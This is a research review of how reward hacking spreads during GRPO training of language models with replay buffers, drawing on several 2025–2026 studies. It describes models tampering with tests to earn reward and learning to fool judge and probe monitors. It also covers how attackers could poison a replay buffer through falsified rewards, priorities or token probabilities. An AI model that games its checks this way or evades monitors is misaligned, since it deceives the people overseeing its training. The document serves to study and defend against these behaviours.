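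As hacks become more common in a group, the advantage of each one shrinks, but their combined push toward hacking grows until they make up half the group. It then falls, reaching zero only when every answer is a hack. In a group of eight, a lone hack has an advantage of 2.65, four hacks have an advantage of 1 each, for a total of 4, and seven have a total of 2.65.

Prime Intellect observed a similar peak in tests that secretly rewarded the word "silver". The hidden reward varied most among answers in the same group within two steps of when use of the word took off, when 34 to 58 percent of answers contained it.

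A second reply is that clipping stops stored hacks from reinforcing the behavior further. This should hold for GRPO once a hack spreads quickly. In Prime Intellect's runs, the share of answers with "silver" rose from almost zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. If it started at 1 percent and grew at a constant rate, it rose by about 22 percent per step. If a single token determines whether the model uses the hack, that token's importance ratio would pass the usual limit of 1.2 after one step, and stored copies of the hack would stop reinforcing it. Later tokens may stay within the limit, but they are already likely once the model has started the hack, so training on them changes little.

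Clipping offers much less protection before the rapid phase, when a hack is new and its probability is rising slowly, because the ratio stays near 1 and every replay has almost its full effect. The protection also depends on the loss. AsymRE and TOPR give a stored success a factor of 1 no matter how likely it has become, so replaying a hack keeps pushing the model toward it.

Age limits are weaker protection. Discarding answers after ten steps hardly changes how often training replays each one. While a hack is spreading, most stored examples of it are also recent. If hacks grow by 22 percent per step, about half of those in a ten-step buffer come from the latest three steps. An age limit would help more after the model had stopped producing the hack.

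### Whether old honest successes slow the takeover

A buffer also contains answers from before the hack spread, and many of them may be honest successes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze a simple model of GRPO in which different types of answer compete. Among the types that the grader accepts, the one that is most common at the start eventually dominates. Let h be the current share of hacks among answers to a problem and s the share of honest successes. It follows from their setup that

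growth of log(h/s) is proportional to h − s

Hacks therefore become less common relative to honest solutions when the model solves a problem honestly 30 percent of the time and hacks it 2 percent of the time. With the same hack rate but an honest success rate of only 0.5 percent, they become more common.

The formula can be extended to replay. Let r be the number of replayed answers per fresh one, and let h′ and s′ be the shares of hacks and honest successes among the replayed answers. If draws are uniform, all accepted answers have the same advantage and importance ratios stay near 1, then

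growth of log(h/s) is proportional to (h − s) + r × (h′ − s′)

If fresh answers are 40 percent hacks and 30 percent honest successes, the right-hand side without replay is +0.10, so hacking gains ground. Now suppose the buffer reflects a slightly earlier model, with 20 percent hacks and 40 percent honest successes, and training adds one stored answer for every two fresh ones. The replay term is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.10, which cancels the hack's gain. Clipping would make replay counteract hacking more strongly, because the hack's decisive token has doubled in probability and replay no longer reinforces it, while stored honest successes keep about three-quarters of their reinforcement.

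In this simplified model, replay slows the spread of hacks while the buffer holds more honest successes than hacks, and speeds it up once hacks outnumber them. A longer age limit prolongs both phases. In the second phase, for example, fresh answers might be 60 percent hacks and 20 percent honest successes, while the buffer holds 45 percent hacks and 30 percent honest successes. The fresh term is then +0.40, and replay adds 0.075.

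Hacking took over sooner when Wu and Tang's limit on correct answers let fewer honest successes into the update, which supports the idea that honest successes slow hacking. They also tried easier problems, which gave the models more honest successes. The 4-billion-parameter model then kept solving problems honestly, but the 3-billion-parameter model, which still solved fewer of them, went back to hacking.

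Training on honest work does not always oppose a hack, however. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a model that trains on its own fresh answers with a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The share of hacks among accepted answers grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

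Here q is the current share of hacks among accepted answers. The vectors s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in which the weights would move to make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself. With replay, the relevant share would be the share of hacks among accepted answers in the whole training batch, which the buffer can raise or lower.

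The first term can have either sign. It is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. For example, honest coding practice may teach a model to write programs that run without errors, a skill it also needs to tamper with tests. Wu and Tang suggest that something similar happened in their second phase, when attempts at honest solutions seemed to teach the models what a passing program looks like. Replaying honest successes might then make later hacks more effective.

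Moya and colleagues also prove that a correction using only the training record (the prompts, answers, rewards, token probabilities and anything computed from them) cannot guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. This is because the record would look the same if the labels "correct" and "hack" were swapped among the accepted answers. Buffer rules based on priorities, ages or tests of model change use only this record, so they may reduce hacking in a particular setting but cannot guarantee it without separate information about which answers are correct.

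### Countdown-Code and hacks planted before reinforcement learning

A few hacks in the training data can have a large effect later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test. It can hack the task by making the test always pass or by changing the numbers or the target. The reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate exact check, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the original problem.

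In the first experiment, eight models went straight into reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the actual task.

Khalifa and colleagues then generated about 16,000 solutions with OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked. The researchers took the six models that had not hacked, trained them to imitate the kept solutions in five passes through the set, and then applied reinforcement learning as before.

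All the models had hacking rates near zero when reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3 percent of problems when it always chose the most likely token, and 85.0 percent when it sampled its tokens. Its accuracy on the real task fell as hacking spread. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent.

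When the researchers removed every hack from the examples and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero during reinforcement learning. The model's true success rate ended at about 78 percent, the highest of any condition they tested on it. Since the rest of the procedure was the same, this shows that the few hacks in the examples caused the difference.

The planted hacks also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test, as o4-mini had done in some examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The tendency to hack also carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the visible tests in 3 percent of the solutions that passed them before any of this training,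 and in 38 percent after it.

To test whether the proportion of hacks mattered, Khalifa and colleagues made sets of 2,000 examples each, in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. They trained three small models on each set before reinforcement learning. The table shows approximate hacking rates late in training.

| Model | 5% hacks | 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
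| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Hacking began latest in the 5 percent arm for all three models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the proportion affected how quickly hacking spread, but all three arms ended with similar rates of hacking.

The two experiments suggest that the concentration of hacks matters more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20 percent of the time after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but about 80 percent of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000. The smaller sets had far fewer examples without hacks, so weaker ability at the task could also explain the higher hacking rate.

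Honest examples may offer some protection. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate was about 60 percent without any imitation training, but only 19 percent after training on the set with 5 percent hacks. The 1,900 honest examples in that set may have made real solutions a more reliable source of reward. The two rates come from separate experiments, and the first is from a final test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

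A contaminated replay buffer resembles this setup because it mixes a few accepted hacks with many honest answers in training. But the planted examples came from a stronger model and could teach the student a hack that it would rarely have found on its own. A buffer normally stores the model's own answers, so it can only repeat hacks that the model has already produced. Imitation training also treats every example as correct and uses no importance ratios or clipping, whereas GRPO weights each stored answer by its advantage and may clip its importance ratio. Finally, the model trained on the planted hacks only before reinforcement learning began, while a buffer keeps adding new answers and removing old ones during it. *Countdown-Code* shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a small initial tendency to hack, but it does not measure how much replay adds to that amplification.

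### What task difficulty implies for buffer rules

Prime Intellect tested how difficulty affects hacking by asking its 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts that met up to nine explicit requirements. The reward combined a visible score for these requirements with a hidden bonus for using the unrelated word "silver". The researchers kept the topic the same but varied how many requirements counted and how the score combined them.

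| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every requirement must be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

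The hack spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, but it also spread quickly when the task was too easy. In both cases, the visible score hardly differed between answers, so the hidden bonus accounted for most of the differences in reward. When the model could still improve at the visible task, the two sources of reward competed and the hack spread more slowly. The table lists one result per setting, from a small model trained without replay. Changing the scoring method changed the shape of the reward as well as the difficulty.

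Thaman (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 leading models as agents on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. Models that almost never used the shortcuts on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. The models had already been trained, so the result doesn't show that training on difficult tasks taught them to use shortcuts.

These findings suggest a risk in rules that favor hard problems. Headroom and absolute-advantage replay both favor those with a single success, which is likely to be a hack if the problem is too hard to solve honestly. ARPO replays a stored success when every fresh attempt has failed, so if the stored success is a hack, there is no honest success to compete with it.

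Favoring hard problems can also reduce hacking, because replaying a rare honest solution may teach the model to solve the problem often enough for honest attempts to earn regular rewards. The effect therefore depends on how many of the accepted answers to hard problems are honest, which cannot be determined from the reward alone.

Rules that favor intermediate difficulty are only a partial solution, because they measure difficulty with the same flawed grader. Suppose the model can pass a problem only by hacking it. Under Fatemi's rule, the problem first goes to the unsolved pool, which delays discovery of the hack. Once the model uses the hack in 5 percent of attempts, the problem's priority is about 0.05, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the attempts are hacks. The rule therefore selects the problem most often when the hack's combined push is greatest.

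The usual admission rule also doesn't screen out problems that are too easy. If all eight answers fully meet the visible requirements but only one contains "silver", the rewards differ and the group can enter the buffer. The answer with "silver" then gets an advantage of 2.65 however small the hidden bonus is, as it would with a lone format bonus.

### An experiment that could settle the question

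*Countdown-Code* would be a suitable setting because its exact check can measure hacking without influencing training. All runs should use the same flawed test as the only source of reward, scored 0 or 1. A formatting bonus would complicate the admission rule. Each replay run should add one stored answer for every two fresh ones and discard stored answers after ten steps.

| Arm | What it tests |
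|---|---|
| Fresh answers only | The baseline rate of hacking |
| 1.5 times as many fresh answers | The effect of larger batches |
| Each answer used once, several steps late | Staleness without repetition |
| Uniform replay | Repetition without a preference |
| Absolute-advantage replay | A preference for rare outcomes |
| Reward-size replay | A preference for accepted answers |
| Absolute-advantage replay with hacks kept out of the buffer | Whether the stored hacks cause the difference |

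The arm with late answers is necessary because staleness alone can disrupt training. *GAC* (2026) reports that GRPO became less stable as the model that generated the data fell further behind, from 8 to 16 to 32 steps. In the last arm, the exact check would filter only the buffer. Fresh hacks would still earn their reward, and other stored answers would replace the removed ones to keep the amount of replay the same.

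Researchers should run every arm twice, once on problems the starting model sometimes solves and once on problems it almost never solves. They should also repeat the absolute-advantage arm with a 60-step age limit, to see whether older honest successes delay the spread of hacking. The main measures would be the share of hacks among fresh answers, the number of updates before that share reaches half, and the true success rate. Researchers should record how often training uses each hack and each honest success, to check whether the replay rules affect these counts as the formulas predict.

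A second test should start from a model that already hacks in about seven of eight attempts. It would compare two versions of absolute-advantage replay, one that includes honest failures and one that replaces them with other stored answers. If the reversed group of eight, with seven hacks and one honest failure, matters in practice, honest attempts should disappear faster in the first version.

The choice of model could determine whether there is any hacking to measure. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get Qwen 3 models to hack through reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In its fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized hacking much more readily. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the experiment should include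 at least one other family.

The experiment would also need many repeated runs. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed. An experiment needs about 40 runs per arm to distinguish a 50 percent takeover rate from an 80 percent one by the usual statistical standards. Measuring the time until takeover could reduce that number. A pilot could use Prime Intellect's setup, where a run took about 30 minutes and cost 64 cents. At that price, 40 runs of each of the seven arms would cost about $180, before the added cost of replay.

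If hacking took over sooner with absolute-advantage replay than with uniform replay, and keeping hacks out of the buffer removed the difference, that would be strong evidence that replaying hacks amplifies them. If answers used after a delay, but only once, had the same effect, staleness would be the more likely cause. If hacking took over later with uniform replay than in either arm without stored answers, that would support the view that replaying old honest successes slows hacking.

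## Removing or rescoring stored answers after a flaw is found

Developers may find and fix a flaw in a grader during training. The repaired grader scores new answers properly, but stored answers keep their rewards and advantages from the old grader. Until those answers leave the buffer, training can keep rewarding a hack that no longer works.

### How long the old rewards last

Suppose 1,000 answers enter the buffer at each step, and training draws 500 stored answers uniformly. In the 50 steps before the repair at step 200, 30 percent of incoming answers were hacks that earned full reward. After the repair, new hacks earn no reward.

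| Rewarded hacks | 10-step age cap | No age limit |
|---|---|---|
| In the buffer at the repair | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Replayed in the first step after it | 150 | 38 |
| Replayed in the 50th step | 0 | 30 |
| Replayed over 200 steps | 825 | 5,200 |

The buffer without an age limit replays fewer hacks per step at first, because it also holds 150 steps of older answers, which make the hacks a smaller share of the buffer. But the number of hacks replayed per step falls slowly, and the total overtakes that of the capped buffer in the 24th step.

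A repair can also cause the model to start learning again from stored hacks that clipping had excluded. Suppose the token that begins a hack had a probability of 40 percent when the model generated a stored answer, and 60 percent at the time of the repair. Its importance ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, which is above GRPO's usual limit of 1.2, so replaying the answer no longer reinforces that token. Training on new, correctly scored answers then lowers the probability to 44 percent. The ratio falls to 1.1, and replaying the stored answer raises the probability again. Park and Chang's test for model change would block such answers only after the model had moved further away from the hack.

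Honest answers also keep outdated advantages. If seven of eight answers hacked the old tests and the eighth failed honestly, the eighth keeps its stored advantage of −2.65, even though the repaired grader would give all eight the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero.

### Deleting, rescoring or reducing weight

Developers can delete the affected answers, rescore them with the repaired grader or reduce their weight in the update. The table shows the effect on a group with one honest success, one hack and six failures.

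| | Honest success | Hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Hack deleted, other advantages kept | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
| Hack deleted, advantages recomputed | +2.45 | – | −0.41 |
| Hack rescored as a failure | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Hack's weight cut to a fifth | +1.73 | +0.35 | −0.58 |

Rescoring one answer changes every advantage in the group, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean and standard deviation. When the hack's reward drops from 1 to 0, the mean falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.33. The buffer must therefore store the text of every answer in the group, since any accepted answer might be a hack. A buffer that stores single answers with fixed advantages, like that of Yoo and colleagues, lacks this information. Any priorities based on advantages also need updating.

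Rescoring cannot recover groups that the buffer never stored. If seven of the eight answers in a group passed the old tests by exploiting a flaw and the eighth actually solved the problem, all eight got the same reward, so the usual admission rule rejected the group. Under the repaired grader, the eighth answer would have been the only success, with an advantage of 2.65.

Rescoring has a precedent in robotics. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained simulated robots from a teacher's preferences between short clips of behavior. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, and the robots learned from the model's scores. Each new round of preferences changed the reward model and left outdated rewards in the replay buffer, so PEBBLE recomputed every stored reward after each change. On a four-legged walking task, with ten runs per version, this relabeling significantly improved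 performance. An earlier preference-based method had avoided the problem by using on-policy algorithms, which need much more data.

Relabeling is simpler in PEBBLE than in GRPO. PEBBLE's learning algorithm uses each stored step's reward directly, so changing one reward doesn't require recomputing a set of advantages. Rescoring in PEBBLE also takes only a pass through the reward model. By contrast, the grader for a language model may have to rerun every stored program, and for an agent, developers may have to reconstruct the state in which the episode ended.

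Rescoring has the advantage of turning stored hacks into counterexamples. While the model still uses the hack, each replay makes it less likely, until clipping stops the decrease at a probability ratio of 0.8. But rescoring also penalizes any sensible analysis that came before the hack.

If developers cannot tell which answers exploited the flaw, they can delete everything the old grader scored. This requires only a record of which grader version scored each answer. A buffer with a ten-step age limit loses ten steps of data, while one with no age limit loses all 200,000 answers in the example, including legitimate successes from before the hack appeared.

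Reducing a stored answer's weight is a compromise for doubtful cases, but the answer still pushes the model in the same direction. If every stored hack in the ten-step buffer keeps a fifth of its weight, the 825 replays still have the same effect as 165 at full weight.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) compared deletion with penalties in an actual replay buffer, though for a small grid game. When a new experience has an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It accepts the experience only if including it does not lower the agent's expected return, as estimated by models first trained on data without hacks. Discarding rejected experiences worked better than storing them with a large negative reward, because the stored penalties discouraged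 the temporary copies from learning the hack, which made the hack harder to detect. This explanation is specific to the method and does not show that deletion is generally better than rescoring.

### Screening and penalties in language models

For language models, the closest evidence comes from experiments on newly generated answers. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared two ways of using a monitor that flags suspected hacks. Screening removes a flagged answer from the update, much like deletion, while a penalty keeps the answer but lowers its reward, much like rescoring.

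They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems. A correct program earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program, and the model could replace that function with its own. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of answers. Without a monitor, it learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79 percent of test answers, and in another 14 percent it solved the problem but still replaced the function.

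The penalty was 3 points, equal to the reward for a correct program. Each combination of monitor and intervention had three runs.

When the monitor was perfect, hacking stayed near zero with penalties and reached 0.9 percent with screening. In both cases, the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

The researchers flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels at random to make it 90 or 70 percent accurate. Penalties prevented hacking better than screening did but harmed coding ability more. With penalties and the 90 percent accurate monitor, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15 percent.

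The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. It was only 80 percent accurate during training with penalties, but none of those runs learned to hack, while one run with screening did.

As the language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified hacks with 67 percent accuracy before training and about 50 percent during it. Penalties still gave some protection because the judge caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of hacks, but the model learned to hack in two of the three screening runs. Coding ability suffered in both cases.

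Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run. At equal monitor accuracy, screening left coding performance 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did. Penalizing a wrongly flagged answer teaches the model to avoid good code, while screening only discards the answer.

Hacking rose slightly even under perfect screening. The monitor did not flag answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function, so replacing it kept earning rewards. A repaired grader would also accept those answers, because the solutions are correct. Rescoring the buffer would therefore leave these examples of the hack in place with full reward.

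### Hacks that the monitor misses

An imperfect filter can strengthen the hacks it misses. Suppose a stored group has four hacks and four honest failures, so each hack has an advantage of +1. A monitor catches three of the hacks. If training deletes those three and recomputes the advantages, the fourth hack's advantage rises to +2. If training rescores the three as failures, it rises to +2.65. Rescoring still reduces the group's total push toward hacking more than deletion does, because it gives the three caught hacks negative advantages. The total falls from 4 to 1.5 with rescoring and to 2 with deletion. But any feature that helped the fourth hack escape detection gets stronger reinforcement.

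*Steering RL Training* describes a run in which a monitor screened out more than half of the answers. Because correct answers were rare, the hacks that the monitor missed dominated the updates.

A penalty can be too small to discourage hacking. With a monitor that catches 90 percent of hacks and a penalty of 3 points, a hack earns 3.5 points when missed and 0.5 when caught, for an average of 0.8. An honest failure earns only the 0.5 points for formatting, so hacking is still the better choice on a problem the model cannot solve. A penalty above 3.33 points would reverse this, but a larger penalty would also take more points from honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

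A later paper by the same researchers, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), tested monitors with ten runs per setting and reported less encouraging results. In most runs, the model still learned to hack when penalized by a language-model judge or by a probe trained on general examples of deception. The probe in the earlier benchmark had worked better, but its training examples included this particular hack. Penalties from a probe also taught the model to change its internal activations so that the probe no longer recognized hacking. Screening with a probe avoided this, although the probe still missed some hacks because of its existing blind spots. With a judge, screening worked no better than penalties.

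Using a second judge to search the buffer may not help much. In three runs where the model trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. Hacks that fooled the judge were more likely to include explanations or print statements that made the altered tests look legitimate. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

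### Discounting advantages by a shortcut score

Wu and Tang developed a monitor that needs no labeled examples of hacking. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut, none of them about programming. The average difference between the model's hidden states for the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut direction". Projecting an answer's hidden state onto this direction gives the answer a score s. The method compares s with the other scores in the group and reduces the reward r if s is above average:

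z = (s − group's average score) / (group's standard deviation, or 0.1 if that is larger)

new reward = r × (1 − α × σ(z)) if z > 0, and r otherwise

The function σ rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. GRPO then computes the advantages from the new rewards. Wu and Tang also tested an additive version, which subtracts α × z from the reward when z is positive.

The strength α strongly affects how much reward a hack keeps. Suppose a hack earns 3.5 points and has z = 1, so σ(z) = 0.73. With α = 1, its reward falls to 0.94 points, which is still more than the 0.5 points for a program that compiles but fails the tests. With α = 2, the setting in the main experiments, its reward falls to −1.6, and no answer with an above-average score keeps a positive reward. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, whose hacking rate fell from 84.0 to 24.9 percent when α rose from 1 to 2.

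The table shows the percentage of test problems each model hacked when it could edit the tests, and the percentage it solved when it couldn't.

| Method | Phi-4-mini, hacked | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacked | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Removing the shortcut direction while generating | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a Claude judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
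| Shortcut score, additive | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Shortcut score, multiplicative | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Trained without the loophole | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The multiplicative version worked best but did not eliminate hacking, possibly because it only compares answers within a group. If all eight answers are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. In principle, the formula also lowers the reward for honest successes with above-average scores, but when there was no loophole, the method reduced Phi-4-mini's share of solved problems only from 15.2 to 15.0 percent.

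The paper is unclear about where the hidden state is read. Its formula section specifies the last token of the prompt, but every answer in a group shares the same prompt, so they would all get the same score. The paper reports different scores for hacks and other answers, which implies that the hidden state was read from the answers themselves.

Wu and Tang applied the method only to fresh answers, but it could also be practical for a buffer. The current model can compute the hidden states of stored answers without generating anything or running tests. The shortcut direction also barely changed during training, so scores from different steps should be roughly comparable. The trainer would have to discount the stored rewards and then recompute the advantages for the whole group, because shrinking only the hack's advantage, as ordinary down-weighting does, would still reinforce the hack.

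### What happens after a loophole closes

Repairing a flaw may lead the model to a related exploit. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose strategies that scored well under written rules, such as airline ticket conditions or drug patent law. Another language model simulated the outcomes. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every loophole that had worked and added it to the rules. Any later strategy that violated a patch received no reward.

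The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five sets of rules. The best scores came early in most of them, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism available, so many later strategies used the same mechanism while complying with the wording of the patch. This happened with the rules for drug patents and credit cards.

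Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found. The experiments used simulated institutions and training without replay, and Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world harm.

If a repaired grader rejects only one form of an exploit, it will still accept stored variants when developers rescore the buffer, and replay can then reinforce those variants. Developers may therefore need to rescore the buffer after every repair, which is possible only if they have kept the original answers. Keeping them also helps if a repair is too strict and rejects honest solutions.

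Deleting too many stored answers after a repair, for example by emptying the buffer, could make a new exploit more likely because it removes honest successes when the model may need them. No experiment has tested this, but hacking took over sooner in Wu and Tang's experiments when fewer honest successes reached the update. Wong and colleagues found that all ten unmonitored runs learned to hack on hard problems, but only six did on easier ones.

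### Updates already made

Deleting an answer does not undo its effect on the model's weights. A model that hacked 60 percent of problems before the repair will still try to hack about 60 percent of them immediately afterward, even if the buffer has been emptied.

Further training with the repaired grader may be slow to remove the model's habit of exploiting the flaw. If every answer in a group uses the old hack, they all get zero reward and the model learns nothing from the group. This will happen often on hard problems that the model rarely solves without the hack. Inserting a stored answer that solved the problem properly into such groups, as ARPO does, would give each hack a negative advantage. A buffer with a long age limit is more likely to contain such an answer from before the hack became common.

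Developers can instead return to a version of the model saved before the hack appeared. They also have to restore or clean the buffer, because hacks stored after the save would otherwise go back into training with their old rewards.

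## Whether an attacker could poison the buffer

Poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. Replay could make poisoning more effective because training may use one inserted answer many times. No published experiment appears to have attacked a language model's replay buffer, so the available evidence comes from the buffer formulas, attacks on game-playing and control agents, and attacks on language models trained without replay.

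### Who could write to the buffer

Outsiders have the most direct access to the buffer when they generate the rollouts. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from a network of computers that anyone with suitable hardware could join. In such a system, a contributor's machine supplies the text of each answer and may also report the answer's reward and token probabilities.

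Attackers could also reach the buffer through agents that browse the web, because the stored episodes include the pages those agents read. Anyone who edits a page can influence what the agent does next without touching the training system. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) consider the public web a practical way to tamper with pretraining data. They add that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, although researchers have studied this less.

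People who provide rewards can deliberately give false ones. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the chatbot Tay, which, shortly after its release, a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks. An employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, could also edit the stored entries directly.

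A stored entry has several fields, and a false value does something different in each.

| Field | What a false value could change |
|---|---|
| Text | Which behavior training reinforces or suppresses |
| Reward | The advantage of every answer in the group |
| Stored token probabilities | The importance ratio, and with it clipping and tests of model change |
| Priority | How often training draws the entry |
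| Timestamp or model version | When the entry expires or loses priority |

A web page can affect only the text and, through it, the reward. An outside machine can falsify any field that the trainer accepts without recomputing, and an insider may be able to falsify every field.

The trainer's arithmetic limits the effect of false values in some of these fields. Suppose a machine reports a reward of 1,000 for one answer in a group of eight, and the others are one honest success and six failures. If the trainer computes the advantages, the inflated answer gets 2.65, the most that any answer in a group of eight can get, while the honest success falls to −0.38, the same as the failures. If the trainer instead accepts a reported advantage, there is no such limit.

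Falsifying stored probabilities could do more to suppress a behavior than to promote one. If an attacker understates a token's stored probability, the token's importance ratio rises. GRPO can then stop reinforcing the token in successful answers and penalize it more heavily in failed ones. INTELLECT-2 limits the second effect by capping the ratio in failed answers at 4.

### How buffer rules scale an insertion

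Suppose a buffer holds 10,000 entries and training draws 500 of them at each step. If all priorities are equal, each entry is drawn 0.05 times per step on average. Now suppose one entry has a priority of 100, the others have a priority of 1, and the chance of drawing an entry is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.6. The inflated entry then counts as much as 100^0.6 = 15.8 ordinary ones, so training draws it about 0.79 times per step.

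| | Draws per step | Over 10 steps | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entry | 0.05 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Priority of 100 | 0.79 | 8 | 400 |
| Priority of 100, cut to a maximum of 5 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 66 |
| Priority of 100, at most 3 draws allowed | 0.79 until the limit | 3 | 3 |

The false priority multiplies the number of draws by about 16, and the lack of an age limit multiplies it by another 50. An entry can stay for 500 steps only if the buffer fills slowly or removes low-priority entries first. Removing low-priority entries first would protect the inserted entry, because its priority would stay higher than that of ordinary entries, even with a decay as slow as FreshPER's.

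In GRPO, drawing the same answer 400 times would not have 400 times the effect of drawing it once, because clipping eventually stops the answer from changing the model further. This protection depends on the stored probability being accurate, and TOPR and AsymRE don't have this protection.

Several poisoned entries can strengthen one another's effect if they show the same behavior. An attacker would need 500 poisoned entries with ordinary priorities to make up 5 percent of replayed answers, but only about 33 with priorities of 100. If training also uses two clean, fresh answers for every replayed one, the poisoned entries make up 1.7 percent of the whole batch.

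The example assumes that an attacker can set the priority. Yoo and colleagues' rule derives priorities from advantages, so training would draw even a lone success in a group of eight only 2.6 times as often as its neighbors, not 16 times. Schaul and colleagues' correction for uneven sampling would also help. At full strength, it would cut the weight of each draw of the inflated entry to about 0.06, but it would also cancel the preference for rare successes.

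### Attacks on classical reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues asked how much an attacker must change the rewards to control what an agent learns. Their attacker sits between the environment and the agent and can add or subtract up to Δ from each reward. The agent uses Q-learning, with a discount factor γ for later rewards. Below one threshold, the agent eventually learns the best policy despite the attack. Above another, the attacker can make it follow a chosen policy in all but a finite number of steps:

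lower threshold = (1 − γ) × g_min / 2

upper threshold = (1 + γ) × g_max / 2

Here g_min is the narrowest margin, over all states, by which the best action beats the next best, and g_max is the widest margin by which the attacker's preferred action falls short in the states the attacker cares about. If γ is 0.9 and every margin is 1, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95, and neither result covers values between them.

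An attack that ignores what the agent has learned so far may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues prove that an adaptive attack, which takes the agent's progress into account, needs only polynomially many steps, provided that it targets few states and can make larger changes to the rewards.

The lower threshold suggests that designing rewards with wide margins between good and bad actions could be a defense. GRPO weakens this defense because dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in reward the same advantage as a large one.

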